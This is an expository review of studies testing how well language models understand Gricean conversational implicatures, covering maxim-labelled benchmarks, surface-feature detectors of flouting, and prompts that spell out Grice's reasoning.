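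The table gives English scores for four of the models, then the average of all 15 in each language.

| | Quality | Quantity | Relation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, English | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4, English | 83.9% | 65.0% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Small, English | 57.8% | 57.2% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, English | 26.7% | 31.1% | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Average, English | 62.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 46.7% |
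| Average, German | 49.8% | 47.3% | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| Average, Korean | 52.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% | 38.3% |
| Average, Chinese | 47.9% | 42.4% | 43.1% | 34.2% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the levels are only of historical interest. Park and colleagues also didn't test people, so we can't tell which questions are hard for people as well as models.

Manner has the lowest average score in all four languages, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and Quality has the highest in every language except German. The questions are translations of one another, so the four sets of results are not independent evidence of these differences. If the Korean Manner questions happened to be difficult, the Manner questions in the other languages probably are too.

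Park and colleagues think breaches of Quality are easiest for models because the remark is literally untrue, which pushes a model towards another meaning. They think wordy or ambiguous remarks are subtler, and note that people also find them difficult. Hu and colleagues conjecture that models can recognise a breach from signs such as unusual length. This might lead one to expect the opposite pattern, because a plain falsehood need not have such signs.

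The answer options may also explain the difference. In a Quality question, Emily, a PhD student, talks at length about a theory, and Charlie says, "You're the professor." The literal option is that Emily was hired as a professor. A model can reject this because it conflicts with the story, without considering what Charlie meant. In the oranges question, the literal option is true, since Charlie's uncle does live in Florida. The literal option is also true in a Quantity question where a student asks for more time and the professor replies, "Rules are rules." In both questions, a model has to reject a true statement because it misses the point, which is harder.

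The categories also differ in the kinds of cases they contain. The Quality questions cover irony, exaggeration and misinformation, while the other three groups include speakers who observe the maxim. Park and colleagues describe Charlie's remark about his uncle as a violation. On Grice's account, though, it probably observes the maxim, since it is as relevant as the passer-by's remark about the garage.

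### Four scores or one?

In English, models rarely do well on one maxim and badly on another, which suggests that the four scores don't measure separate abilities. Across the 15 models, the correlation between any two of the scores is between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

Such high correlations are unsurprising when the models range from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3 Opus, because the stronger ones do better at almost everything. Park and colleagues compared their English results with published scores on other tests for 11 of the models. MATH, a test of competition mathematics, ranked the models almost identically, with only two of the 55 pairs in the opposite order. The correlations therefore show that each score mostly reflects a model's general ability. They don't show that the four maxims require a single skill, since irony and algebra are different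 skills and still produce nearly the same ranking.

A model's individual profile could still be informative, but 60 questions measure it only roughly. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so GPT-4's 65% on Quantity and 70% on Manner could easily differ by chance. Mistral Small's 22-point gap between the same two maxims is harder to attribute to chance. The separate scores therefore add a little information to a single total, mostly about large gaps.

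### A Chinese comedy, labelled by maxim

Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, found no consistent order of difficulty among the maxims. Their test, SwordsmanImp, uses 200 dialogues from the comedy *My Own Swordsman*, which Cao and colleagues later used for PILAPS. The dialogues average almost seven turns. Each question has a correct option, a literal option and two distractors related to the scene.

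Three of the researchers checked every remark against each of Grice's specific rules, such as "be brief", and labelled it with every maxim it broke. The 200 questions have 242 labels: 76 for Quality, 33 for Quantity, 71 for Relation and 62 for Manner.

GPT-4 chose the correct option 94% of the time and scored above 90% on every maxim. Ten Chinese undergraduates averaged 93.1% on a sample of 32 questions. Yue and colleagues give exact scores by maxim for four open models:

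| | Quality | Quantity | Relation | Manner | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalLM (14B) | 80.3% | 81.8% | 76.1% | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| BLOOMZ (7.1B) | 50.0% | 63.6% | 54.9% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2 (13B) | 43.4% | 36.4% | 45.1% | 46.8% | 42.5% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 (13B) | 39.5% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 45.2% | 41.5% |

Manner was the easiest maxim here for three of the four models, though only narrowly for two of them. It was the hardest in MultiPragEval. The differences between maxims were not statistically significant for models or for people. The human result is weak evidence because the sample had only eight questions per maxim and people got nearly all of them right.

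Yue and colleagues suggest that no differences between maxims appeared because many of the dialogues break several at once. But the 200 questions have only 242 labels, so at most about a fifth of them can have more than one. The published percentages also imply that all four open models did better on questions with several labels than on the rest, perhaps because a remark that is false, irrelevant and long-winded gives more clues that the speaker means something else.

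Not every question involves flouting. In an example from Yue and colleagues, Wei lets slip that she sneaked out of her home. When Xiaoguo challenges her, she claims she meant that she skated out, since the same Chinese word can mean both. The correct option is that she is trying to cover up her slip. Yue and colleagues label her excuse a breach of Quality, Quantity and Manner. Because Wei wants Xiaoguo to accept the excuse, the breach is a violation, like Henry's claim in PragMega that he had been reading.

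### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Yue and colleagues also asked five of the models to explain, in their own words, the implicature in each of 32 dialogues. Fifteen linguistics students rated each explanation, apparently out of five, for logic, fluency and reasonability. Reasonability meant how well the explanation matched the researchers' interpretation.

| | Correct choices | Reasonability of explanations |
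|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 4.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% | 3.17 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 (13B) | 41.5% | 2.34 |
| CausalLM (14B) | 78.5% | 2.33 |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2 (13B) | 42.5% | 2.11 |

CausalLM chose correctly far more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo but explained the remarks much less well. Yue and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions are not enough to test a model.

In one scene, Shitou has just been sick from drinking and calls for more. Xiangyu asks him, "Aren't you capable of drinking a thousand ounces in one gulp?" She is mocking him and means he can't drink any more. GPT-4 recognised the sarcasm, though it interpreted her question as doubt about his capacity for alcohol. OpenBuddy-Llama2 interpreted it as acceptance of his drinking.

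CausalLM's low rating may partly reflect trouble with writing. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. When they had it write an answer instead, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 31.5%, and it gave no definite answer to more than half the questions. Its explanation of Xiangyu's remark was broadly correct but contained a stray English phrase and some meaningless characters. A model can therefore fail to explain an implicature either because it missed the speaker's meaning or because it can't put that meaning into words. GPT-4 did well on both tasks, so not every model had a gap between choosing and explaining.

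### What makes Manner difficult

Two other studies also report poor results on Manner. Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, a paper from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, gave the same 36 questions to people and models. They covered six kinds of wording, with six questions each:

- sarcasm, for Quality;
- "some" and numbers, for Quantity; and
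- double negation and roundabout ways of expressing cause or ability, for Manner.

Kang did not test the maxim of Relation. Each of the 36 questions had two options, and the literal one was correct in 15, so a model that always chose the hidden meaning would have got those 15 wrong.

The 20 people in the final analysis got about 92% right. They did best on sarcasm, at 99.2%, and worst on roundabout statements of cause, at 79.2%. No other difference between two kinds of wording was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini got 31 questions right and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29. Both answered every Quantity question correctly and did worst on statements of ability. Each kind had only six questions, so one mistake lowers a model's score on that kind by 17 percentage points. The differences between kinds were not significant for the models.

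The answer key may also be wrong about some Manner questions. In one, Alex says, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." The answer key's reading is that she could have painted it but didn't. Kang acknowledges that Alex might instead be leaving open whether she painted it. The Quantity questions are clearer. "I've done some of it", said of homework, normally means that some remains. Kang's results therefore compare a familiar generalised implicature with a rarer and less certain one.

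Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, tested similar wordings on a larger scale, using pairs of sentences that can show whether a model responds to the wording at all. "The intruders caused the victims to die" suggests that the killing was indirect, while "The intruders killed the victims" suggests that it was direct. A model passed only if it assigned a higher probability to "indirectly" after the first sentence and to "directly" after the second.

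A model that guessed each answer independently would pass 25% of the pairs. On 96 pairs about causes, none of the seven models passed more than about 6%. On 123 pairs about ability, six passed none. They nearly always preferred the same reading whichever sentence came first. This failure to respond to the difference in wording gave them about 50% when Cong scored the sentences separately, the same score they would get by guessing.

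One likely cause is the answer prior. If a model finds "killed directly" more probable than "killed indirectly" in any context, a small change in the sentence may not change which one it ranks higher. Cong corrected the scores for length but not for this bias, so the models may have been more sensitive to the wording than the results suggest. Six of the seven models had about seven billion parameters or fewer. RoBERTa, the oldest, did best on ability, passing 21% of the pairs, which rose to 49% after Cong removed the question "What does the speaker intend to convey?"

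Cong also gave two newer models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, pairs such as "I'm not unaware of it" and "I'm slightly aware of it", and asked whether a stated relation between the sentences, such as implication, was correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted that the first sentence implies the second for only 24% of such pairs, and Gemini for 83%. The task has two serious faults. The stated relation was always correct according to the key, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The key also counts "I'm not unaware of it" as implying "I'm damn well aware of it", though a speaker would mean either slightly aware or very aware, so a model that settled on one reading would lose marks for rejecting the other.

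"Manner" therefore means different things in different tests. Kang and Cong used slightly unusual phrases, such as "had the ability to", with little context. In a Manner question from MultiPragEval, Charlie tells Emily that he wants to go out with her, and she replies that she likes him as a friend but isn't in the right frame of mind to meet someone. Most readers will recognise a polite refusal, whatever they think of its length. A model could fail on Kang and Cong's phrases and still understand Emily's reply.

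### One remark, several maxims

Emily's refusal also shows how uncertain the labels are. Park and colleagues classify it under Manner because it is indirect and ambiguous, but one could equally well classify it under Quantity, because she says more than is needed to refuse.

Schwellenbach quotes Grice's own later admission that the maxims lack the "degree of mutual independence" that his layout seems to require. Grice particularly doubted whether Relation was independent of Quantity. A speaker should be as informative "as is required", and what is required depends on what is relevant. Horn's two principles and relevance theory's single one remove some of the boundaries between maxims.

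Schwellenbach argues that the maxims overlap because of Grice's wording, and that suitably reworded principles operate independently. For instance, a reply can give too little information and still be relevant. Even if that is right, many remarks break several maxims, and experts disagree about which. The linguist Geoffrey Leech held that "Can you pass me the salt?" breaks all four to some extent, while Schwellenbach thinks it breaks only the one about informativeness.

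One of Schwellenbach's examples could go under three headings. It is raining, and a colleague and rival of Ann's walks past with a malicious smile (names added). Ben says to Ann, "You love that gentleman, don't you?" She replies, "Oh, what a wonderful day to go for a swim outside, don't you think?"

- Her remark breaks Quality because the day is plainly not wonderful.
- It breaks Relation because it has nothing to do with the colleague.
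- It breaks Quantity because Ben wanted to know what she thinks of him, and she has told him nothing.

Schwellenbach finds two implicatures, that the weather is bad and that Ann doesn't want to think about the man. The best label may therefore be irony if the correct option is about the weather, and evasion if it is about the man.

The choice affects a model's scores. Suppose a test has 20 clear questions for each of these maxims, and a model gets 12 right on Quality, 10 on Quantity and 10 on Relation. The test also has 10 questions like Ann's, and the model gets all of them right.

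| Label for the ten questions | Quality | Quantity | Relation | All 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 73% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Quantity | 60% | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Relation | 60% | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| All three | 73% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but it seems to be best at Quality in the first, Quantity in the second and Relation in the third. Giving every applicable label, as Yue and colleagues do, avoids an arbitrary choice, but it counts the same answers three times and makes the scores more alike.

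Even a few doubtful labels could matter in MultiPragEval. In English, the models scored about nine points higher on Quality than on Relation on average. If three Quality questions that a model got right were relabeled as Relation, and three Relation questions that it got wrong were relabeled as Quality, its Quality score would fall by five points and its Relation score would rise by five, enough to reverse a gap of that size. Neither Park and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues report how often independent annotators chose the same maxim. In their survey *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, Krause and Vossen (2024) warn more generally that researchers often reduce the maxims to simplified or yes-or-no categories.

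A better comparison would keep the story, the intended meaning and the wrong options the same and change only the reply. Barb could decline Paul's party invitation with "Oh, look at the time", "I'll be on the moon that night" or "I anticipate a condition of non-attendance". If a model understood the first two and missed the third, the difficulty would more plausibly come from Manner.

### Quantity and human listeners

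Yue and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2006 and 2021, as evidence that people are less sensitive to breaches of Quantity than of other maxims. Models don't show the same weakness. In MultiPragEval, their average score on Quantity is always higher than on Manner, and in Kang's study the two prompted models made no mistakes on Quantity.

However, being insensitive to a breach is different from misunderstanding an implicature. A listener who doesn't notice or mind an unnecessary detail can still understand "Rules are rules", or infer "not all" from "some", where the speaker has broken no maxim. In fact, Kang cites 2016 work by Wilson and Katsos in which adults interpreted Quantity implicatures more consistently than Manner ones. Researchers could test models' sensitivity to breaches by asking them whether a reply gives too much or too little information, but Park, Yue, Kang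 and their colleagues asked only what the speaker meant.

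## Can flouting be detected from the surface of the text?

A program might notice that a reply is odd without understanding it. Hu and colleagues suspected that models could detect a flouted maxim from unusual length, a rare construction or a jump in meaning. A program can measure these surface features in the text itself, and each of Grice's groups of maxims suggests a different one.

### A signal for each maxim

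The obvious measure for Quantity is length. A program can compare a reply's word count with that of typical answers to similar questions, and measure how much of the reply repeats itself or the question. Crude measures sometimes work, as in a 2020 study by Tewari and colleagues, cited by Krause and Vossen, in which simple measures of sentence structure agreed well with people's judgements of navigation instructions.

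For Relation, a program can convert the question and the reply into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts with related meanings. If **a** and **b** are the two lists, the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent a remark and its reply is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. A low value suggests that the reply has changed the subject.

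For Manner, a program can measure how improbable the wording is. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | earlier words)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Averaging surprisal over the words of a reply makes long and short replies comparable, but it can hide an odd phrase. For instance, the word "of" is almost certain after "produced a series", so it lowers the average.

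To detect flouting of Quality, a program can look for a clash between the remark and the situation. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system that does this for sarcasm. One component rates the remark's literal sentiment from −1 to 1, ignoring context. The system then compares this rating with the sentiment that social norms would lead people to expect. Detecting a false statement of fact instead requires factual knowledge, such as that Saskatchewan has no city called Toronto. Flouting of Quality is therefore only partly detectable from the surface, because the remark has to be compared with something outside it.

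### One question and four replies

Suppose Omar's sister hosted a dinner and burnt the chicken. Nora has heard about it, and Omar knows she has. She asks him, "How was your sister's dinner?" The table compares a plain answer with four replies that each flout a maxim. All the measurements except the word counts are invented for illustration. The last column shows how far the reply's sentiment is from −0.8, the score one might expect from a guest at a ruined dinner.

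| Reply | Maxim flouted | Words | Similarity to question | Average surprisal (bits) | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was awful." | None | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.1 |
| "We had soup at seven, bread at ten past, more bread at half past, and then we put on our coats and went home." | Quantity | **24** | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| "Is that a new coat?" | Relation | 5 | **0.1** | 4 | 0.9 |
| "She subjected a chicken to prolonged heat." | Manner | 7 | 0.4 | **9** | 0.6 |
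| "It was a triumph." | Quality | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | **1.7** |

Each flouting stands out in one column. A program that flagged any reply with more than 15 words, a similarity below 0.3, a surprisal above 7 bits or a sentiment gap above 1 would catch all four floutings and leave the plain answer unflagged.

A word limit works less well on real replies. Omar could also flout Quantity by saying too little, as in "There was food", which has the same number of words as "It was awful." A guest who enjoyed a long dinner and wanted to describe every course would exceed the limit without flouting anything.

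### A children's test for small models

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* shows how much average surprisal alone can detect. It builds on a 1996 test by Surian and colleagues, in which children listened to recorded conversations between three puppets. One puppet asked a question, the other two answered, and the child had to say which had given the silly or funny answer. When asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet said "With milk" and the other said "In a cup." When asked where they lived, one said London and the other said the moon.

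The researchers had GPT-4 write more conversations on the same patterns, then corrected them by hand. The final test has 2,250 items but only 125 distinct conversations, 25 for each maxim. The other items are copies with the question reworded or the speakers' names changed.

The researchers didn't ask the models which answer was silly, but scored each answer by the logarithm of its probability after the question, divided by its length in tokens. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is average surprisal with the sign reversed. A model got an item right if the answer that kept the maxim had the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. Half of the small models fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and the researchers approximated the score for these.

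The small models come from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on limited text, partly inspired by how children learn. The researchers tested four designs, each in one version trained on under 10 million words and another on under 100 million. They compared these models with OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and with the children's scores from the 1996 study.

| | Quantity: say enough | Quantity: don't say too much | Quality | Relation | Politeness | Overall |
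|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 million words, average of four models | 48% | 47% | 69% | 61% | 63% | 58% |
| Under 100 million words, average of four models | 58% | 59% | 74% | 70% | 64% | 65% |
| OLMo-1B, 3 trillion tokens | 76% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 67% | 79% |
| Eight children, average age six to seven | 58% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 86% |

More training text helped with every maxim, but least with Politeness, where four of the eight small models scored higher than OLMo-1B. The small models did best on Quality. The researchers suggest that truthfulness is easier to learn from limited text because words such as "live" and "London" often occur together, while judging how much information a question calls for takes more sensitivity to context.

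One small model, a version of RoBERTa, scored only 33% on saying enough, meaning it usually preferred the uninformative answer. This is probably because vague answers are often predictable. In reply to "What did you get for Christmas?", "A gift" breaks the maxim and "A toy train" follows it, but any particular present is improbable because there are so many possibilities. A test based on surprisal can therefore flag the informative answer instead of the one that says too little.

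The comparison with children is rough. Each child heard five conversations per maxim, so each of the children's percentages rests on only 40 answers. OLMo-1B's lead on saying enough, 76% to 58%, may partly reflect this small sample. The tasks also differ, since a child had to pick out the silly answer, while a model only had to assign it a lower probability. The researchers acknowledge that some answers may have scored badly because people rarely say them, since the scoring did not subtract each answer's prior probability. The test also has no items for Manner, where surprisal ought to be most useful.

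### The same words, with and without flouting

In the test by Cao and colleagues, Bianka gives her date the same answer as the puppet, "I live on the moon." The answer is false in both cases, and the child is right to call the puppet's answer silly. But only Bianka flouts a maxim, because she is using the answer to refuse to give her address.

Two of Omar's replies can vary in the same way, depending on what he and Nora know.

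| Reply | The situation | What Omar is doing |
|---|---|---|
| "It was a triumph." | Both know about the chicken, and Omar knows that Nora knows | Flouting Quality to say that the dinner was a disaster |
| "It was a triumph." | Omar thinks that Nora hasn't heard about the chicken | Lying |
| "It was a triumph." | Omar thinks that Nora means his other sister, whose dinner went well | Making an honest mistake |
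| "Is that a new coat?" | Omar expects Nora to see that he is avoiding the question | Flouting Relation to say that he would rather not discuss it |
| "Is that a new coat?" | Omar hopes that Nora will forget what she asked | Evading the question covertly |
| "Is that a new coat?" | Omar didn't hear the question | Starting a conversation |

A program that measures only the question and the reply must give the same verdict on all three uses of "It was a triumph." Suppose that six out of ten people who say this to Nora are being ironic. The program can do no better than flag all ten, with four false alarms. The sentiment gap takes the situation into account, but it doesn't help because it is the same whether or not Nora has heard about the burnt chicken.

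The text may still contain the difference between the cases. A test item usually includes a story, and the story may say that Nora's friend told her about the chicken. A language model could use this to tell irony from a lie. But it would have to work out what Omar believes Nora knows, and none of the four signals measures that.

### Implicatures with no breach

A program that looked for a further meaning only after finding a breach would also miss implicatures that involve no breach. If Omar replies "Some of it was edible", Nora will conclude that some of it wasn't, even though the reply is short, relevant, true and plainly worded. As with "Some athletes smoke", she reasons from the stronger statement that Omar could have made and didn't.

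Omar could also say "The fire brigade came." This implies that the dinner went badly, and it is as relevant as Barb's "I have to work" to the question about Paul's party. But it shares no words with Nora's question, and few people say it about a dinner, so a program might well flag it as breaking both Relation and Manner, although Omar has broken neither.

### Accuracy and false alarms in recent detectors

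*Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin et al., 2025) describes a competition in which teams built programs to detect breaches of all four groups of maxims. The test material came from debates between simulated users and systems that were supposed to argue against them. The organisers adapted the maxims to debate. For example, a reply satisfied Quality if it followed from the arguments that the system had retrieved, and Relation if it fitted the conversation and opposed the user. Human experts judged the replies in 20 debates.

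The organisers scored each program by its F1, which combines two measures. Here precision is the share of the replies a program passes that really satisfy the maxim, and recall is the share of satisfactory replies that it passes:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best entry, which prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.64 across the maxims. A baseline that passed every reply without reading it averaged 0.67. F1 is generous to such a baseline because it gives no direct credit for catching a breach. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many breaches Gemini did catch:

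| | Satisfactory replies that Gemini wrongly flagged | Breaches that it caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 14% | 21% |
| Quality | 34% | 5% |
| Relation | 1% | 18% |
| Manner | 1% | 1% |

Gemini flagged replies that satisfied Quality more often than replies that didn't. Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 79% of the replies that satisfied Quantity.

Pooling the judges did not solve the problem. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) combined the verdicts of six language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, with ten surface measures such as length, word overlap, readability and repetition. It estimated each judge's accuracy from how well that judge agreed with the others. The rank correlation between these estimates and the judges' official scores was 0.50 for Relation and practically zero for Manner. The models often agreed because they shared habits,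 especially when they came from the same company.

In one of their examples, a user argued that the Earth is round, and the debating system, which was supposed to disagree, replied that measurements and the positions of the stars support this too. The experts failed the reply on all four maxims because it took the user's side, but all six model judges passed it on all four. The reply was concise, fluent and on topic, so it would probably also have passed tests based on length, wording and similarity.

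Work on sarcasm provides more direct evidence that models rely on surface features. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested models that accept speech, in English and Mandarin Chinese. Adding the speaker's voice made the models wrongly report sarcasm more often but did not help them find more of the real cases. The researchers then altered only the pitch and the pauses in recordings, and got false alarm rates of up to 60%. Neither alteration matched how sarcastic speech in the recordings differed from sincere speech, so the models were responding to a stereotype of expressive speech. Surface features of written text can also mislead models. *Commander-GPT* (2025) mentions a sarcasm detector that tends to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm.

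Detectors of political evasion do better. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to classify answers that four US presidents gave in interviews. The best program reached an average F1 of 0.89 at sorting answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. With nine finer categories, such as dodging, deflection and partial answers, the best score was 0.68, no better than the organisers' baseline. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives enough detail about one of the top three programs to calculate its false alarm rate. The program's first stage wrongly labelled about 12% of clear replies as ambivalent or as non-replies.

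We can learn little about surface features from these results, because the leading programs all prompted large language models, often to reason step by step. Evasion also differs from flouting, because a politician who hopes nobody will notice a dodge is violating a maxim, and one who openly declines to answer is opting out. The "ambivalent" category includes both dodges and answers the speaker gives only by implication, so a correct label doesn't show whether there is an implicature to recover. Thomas and colleagues warn against using a program's output as stand-alone evidence about a politician.

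People disagree about many of these labels too. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the political interviews, kappa was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but 0.43 for telling implicit answers from overly general ones. In *CEI* (2026), a test of how models interpret indirect remarks, three people judged each remark. Their kappa was 0.25 for sarcasm and irony and 0.06 for deflection. A detector's score against such labels is hard to interpret because some of its apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

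### Finding the breach and missing the purpose

In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025) had twelve models and a group of human annotators judge witnesses' replies in cross-examinations from three American trials. They judged whether each reply broke a maxim and whether it helped or harmed the witness's side. The average kappa between models and people for judging breaches was 0.80 for Relation, 0.52 for Manner and 0.93 for Quality, which in this study included Quantity.

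The figures are high partly because breaches were rare. The version of kappa the researchers used for breaches assumes that two judges would agree half the time by chance. If only one reply in twenty broke a maxim, a program that never flagged a breach would agree with people 95% of the time and get a kappa of 0.90. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the opposite fault and judged nearly every maxim broken.

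Models and people agreed little on whether a reply helped or harmed the witness's side (kappa 0.14), while people agreed with each other more (0.59). In one exchange, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she falsified an incident report. She answers that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one. A trusting listener will take this as flouting Relation and conclude that she is denying the charge, while a more suspicious listener will notice that she has avoided an outright denial, which she might later have to take back. The answer helps her on either reading, at least for the moment. GPT-4o identified the deflection but rated the answer as harmful to her case.

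## Does reasoning through the maxims help a model find the meaning?

GPT-4o identified the flight attendant's deflection but misjudged its effect. In Grice's account, a listener notices that the speaker has broken a maxim and then works out why. If models go wrong because they skip the first step or fail to build on it, spelling out the steps should help. Researchers have tried this with worked examples, summaries of the theory, and a program that carries out Grice's steps one at a time.

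### Worked examples of Grice's reasoning

Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, put two worked inferences into the prompt before asking text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, to interpret indirect answers as yes or no. In one of them, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he says, "I have to work late." The worked answer runs as follows:

1. Taken literally, Juan's reply doesn't answer the question and seems irrelevant.
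2. Esther has no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating, so he must want her to infer an answer from his words and from background knowledge.
3. The relevant knowledge is that work usually takes priority over a party at the same time.
4. Juan therefore means that he won't be going.

The table compares this prompt with two simpler ones. BIG-bench is a large collection of tests to which many research groups contributed.

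| | No examples | Solved examples without reasoning | Two worked inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 492 exchanges from BIG-bench | 68% | 77% | 91% |
| 600 exchanges used by Ruis and colleagues | 63% | 71% | 87% |

The worked inferences brought the model level with the human average of 86.2% on the second set. Kim and colleagues conclude that hearers can work out implicatures as Grice described. But they didn't try equally detailed reasoning that left the maxims out, so we can't tell which part of the worked answer helped. The third step may account for most of the improvement. When the model had to interpret "He is as strong as an ox" as an answer to "Can he walk now?", it wrote that exceptional strength implies being able to walk. The model needed that fact, and could look for it without any mention of Grice. Juan's reply, like Barb's, breaks no maxim.

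### A summary of the theory

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a short summary of Grice's theory in the prompt and told the model to reason in line with it. In another prompt, they did the same with relevance theory, which has no maxims. They also used two baseline prompts, one requesting only the answer and the other telling the model to think step by step. None of the prompts included solved examples. They tested the models on 520 PragMega questions about white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and flouted maxims.

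Sato and colleagues also tried prompts that named a theory without explaining it, including one they had made up, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatics". In this theory, the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and hearer are, and anything said within 50 centimetres is a command.

| | Better baseline | Summary of Grice | Summary of relevance theory | Grice's theory, named only | Distance theory, named only |
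|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| phi-4 (14B) | 78.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.6% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 72.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

The summary of Grice raised every model's score by 3.5 to 9.6 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 3.2, which doesn't match its table.) Naming Grice's theory without explaining it added about one to three points for most models, but naming the invented theory worked better for three of the six models and almost as well for GPT-4o. The small gain from a name probably doesn't come from what the models know about Grice, then. The word "pragmatics" may be enough to make a model look beyond the literal meaning. Explaining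 the distance theory removed the benefit, and phi-4's score fell to 67.8%, well below its baseline.

The full summary of Grice led to higher scores than every control prompt. The controls included another invented theory, an instruction to make a plan first, and real theories from unrelated fields, such as graph theory. The summary's content must therefore matter, but the maxims may not be the useful part. With relevance theory, three of the models scored within a point of their scores with Grice, and one of the others scored higher with it than with Grice.

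Both summaries also direct the model to implied meanings. According to the Gricean one, hearers who detect a mismatch suppose the speaker means "something more or different than the literal meaning". Since the literal option is wrong in all five tasks, this hints at the answer, as did the most successful theory-of-mind prompt in PILAPS. The control closest to this hint is the second invented theory, in which an expression means whatever most people take it to mean and dictionary definitions are secondary. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.5 points but lowered Llama's by 4.3. Sato and colleagues didn't test the hint without any theory, and they acknowledge that they haven't established why their method works.

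### Irony gains more than evasion

On average across the six models, the Gricean summary raised scores by about 11 points on irony, 6 on indirect requests, 5 on Maxims and 2 or 3 on metaphor, compared with the better baseline for each task. Scores on white lies fell by about 2 points. The gain on Maxims was only the third-largest, although a summary of the maxims ought to be most useful on those items.

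Only the stronger models gained much on Maxims. GPT-4o went from 78% to 89%, GPT-4o-mini from 56% to 68% and phi-4 from 65% to 73%. Qwen2.5-14B gained 2 points, while the two smallest models lost 1 to 3 points. The 95 Maxims questions are probably 19 stories, each with its options in five different orders, as in the study by Hu and colleagues. If so, GPT-4o's gain is equivalent to answering about two more stories correctly.

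In one story, Samantha tells her father that her fiancé is an innocent person. He replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The correct option is that he thinks she is wrong about her fiancé. GPT-4o answered wrongly with both baseline prompts but correctly with all four prompts that named or explained Grice's theory or relevance theory.

The hint may help more with irony because a model that knows an ironic remark isn't meant literally can often find the meaning by reversing it. There is no such rule for getting from "The latte is unbelievable here" to Jane's wish to avoid the subject.

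Scores on white lies fell most in the two smallest models, by 10 and 11 points. This may be because a white lie, such as Henry's claim to have been reading, is a violation, so a prompt that tells a model to treat every mismatch as a sign of a further meaning is misleading.

### Grice's steps as a program

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) turns the pattern into a program that gives each step to a separate module. Most modules are prompts to the same language model.

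In one of their stories, Betsy has seen a mutual friend, Alex, in a talent show, and someone asks her how it went. "Alex sang a song" gives too little information and suggests that the performance was dull. "Danny's performance was excellent" is irrelevant and suggests that Betsy doesn't want to discuss Alex's. The program interprets a reply in four steps:

1. One module checks the reply against nine assumptions based on the maxims, such as that it is relevant, and lists those it judges broken. A separate check looks for unusual wording.
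2. A second module picks one breach from the list. It takes the breach whose description gains most in probability once the model has seen the reply, which is the same correction that researchers make for the answer prior.
3. A third module tells the model about this breach and asks for four guesses at what Betsy is trying to convey.
4. A final module matches each guess to one of the four answer options, and the option with the most matches wins.

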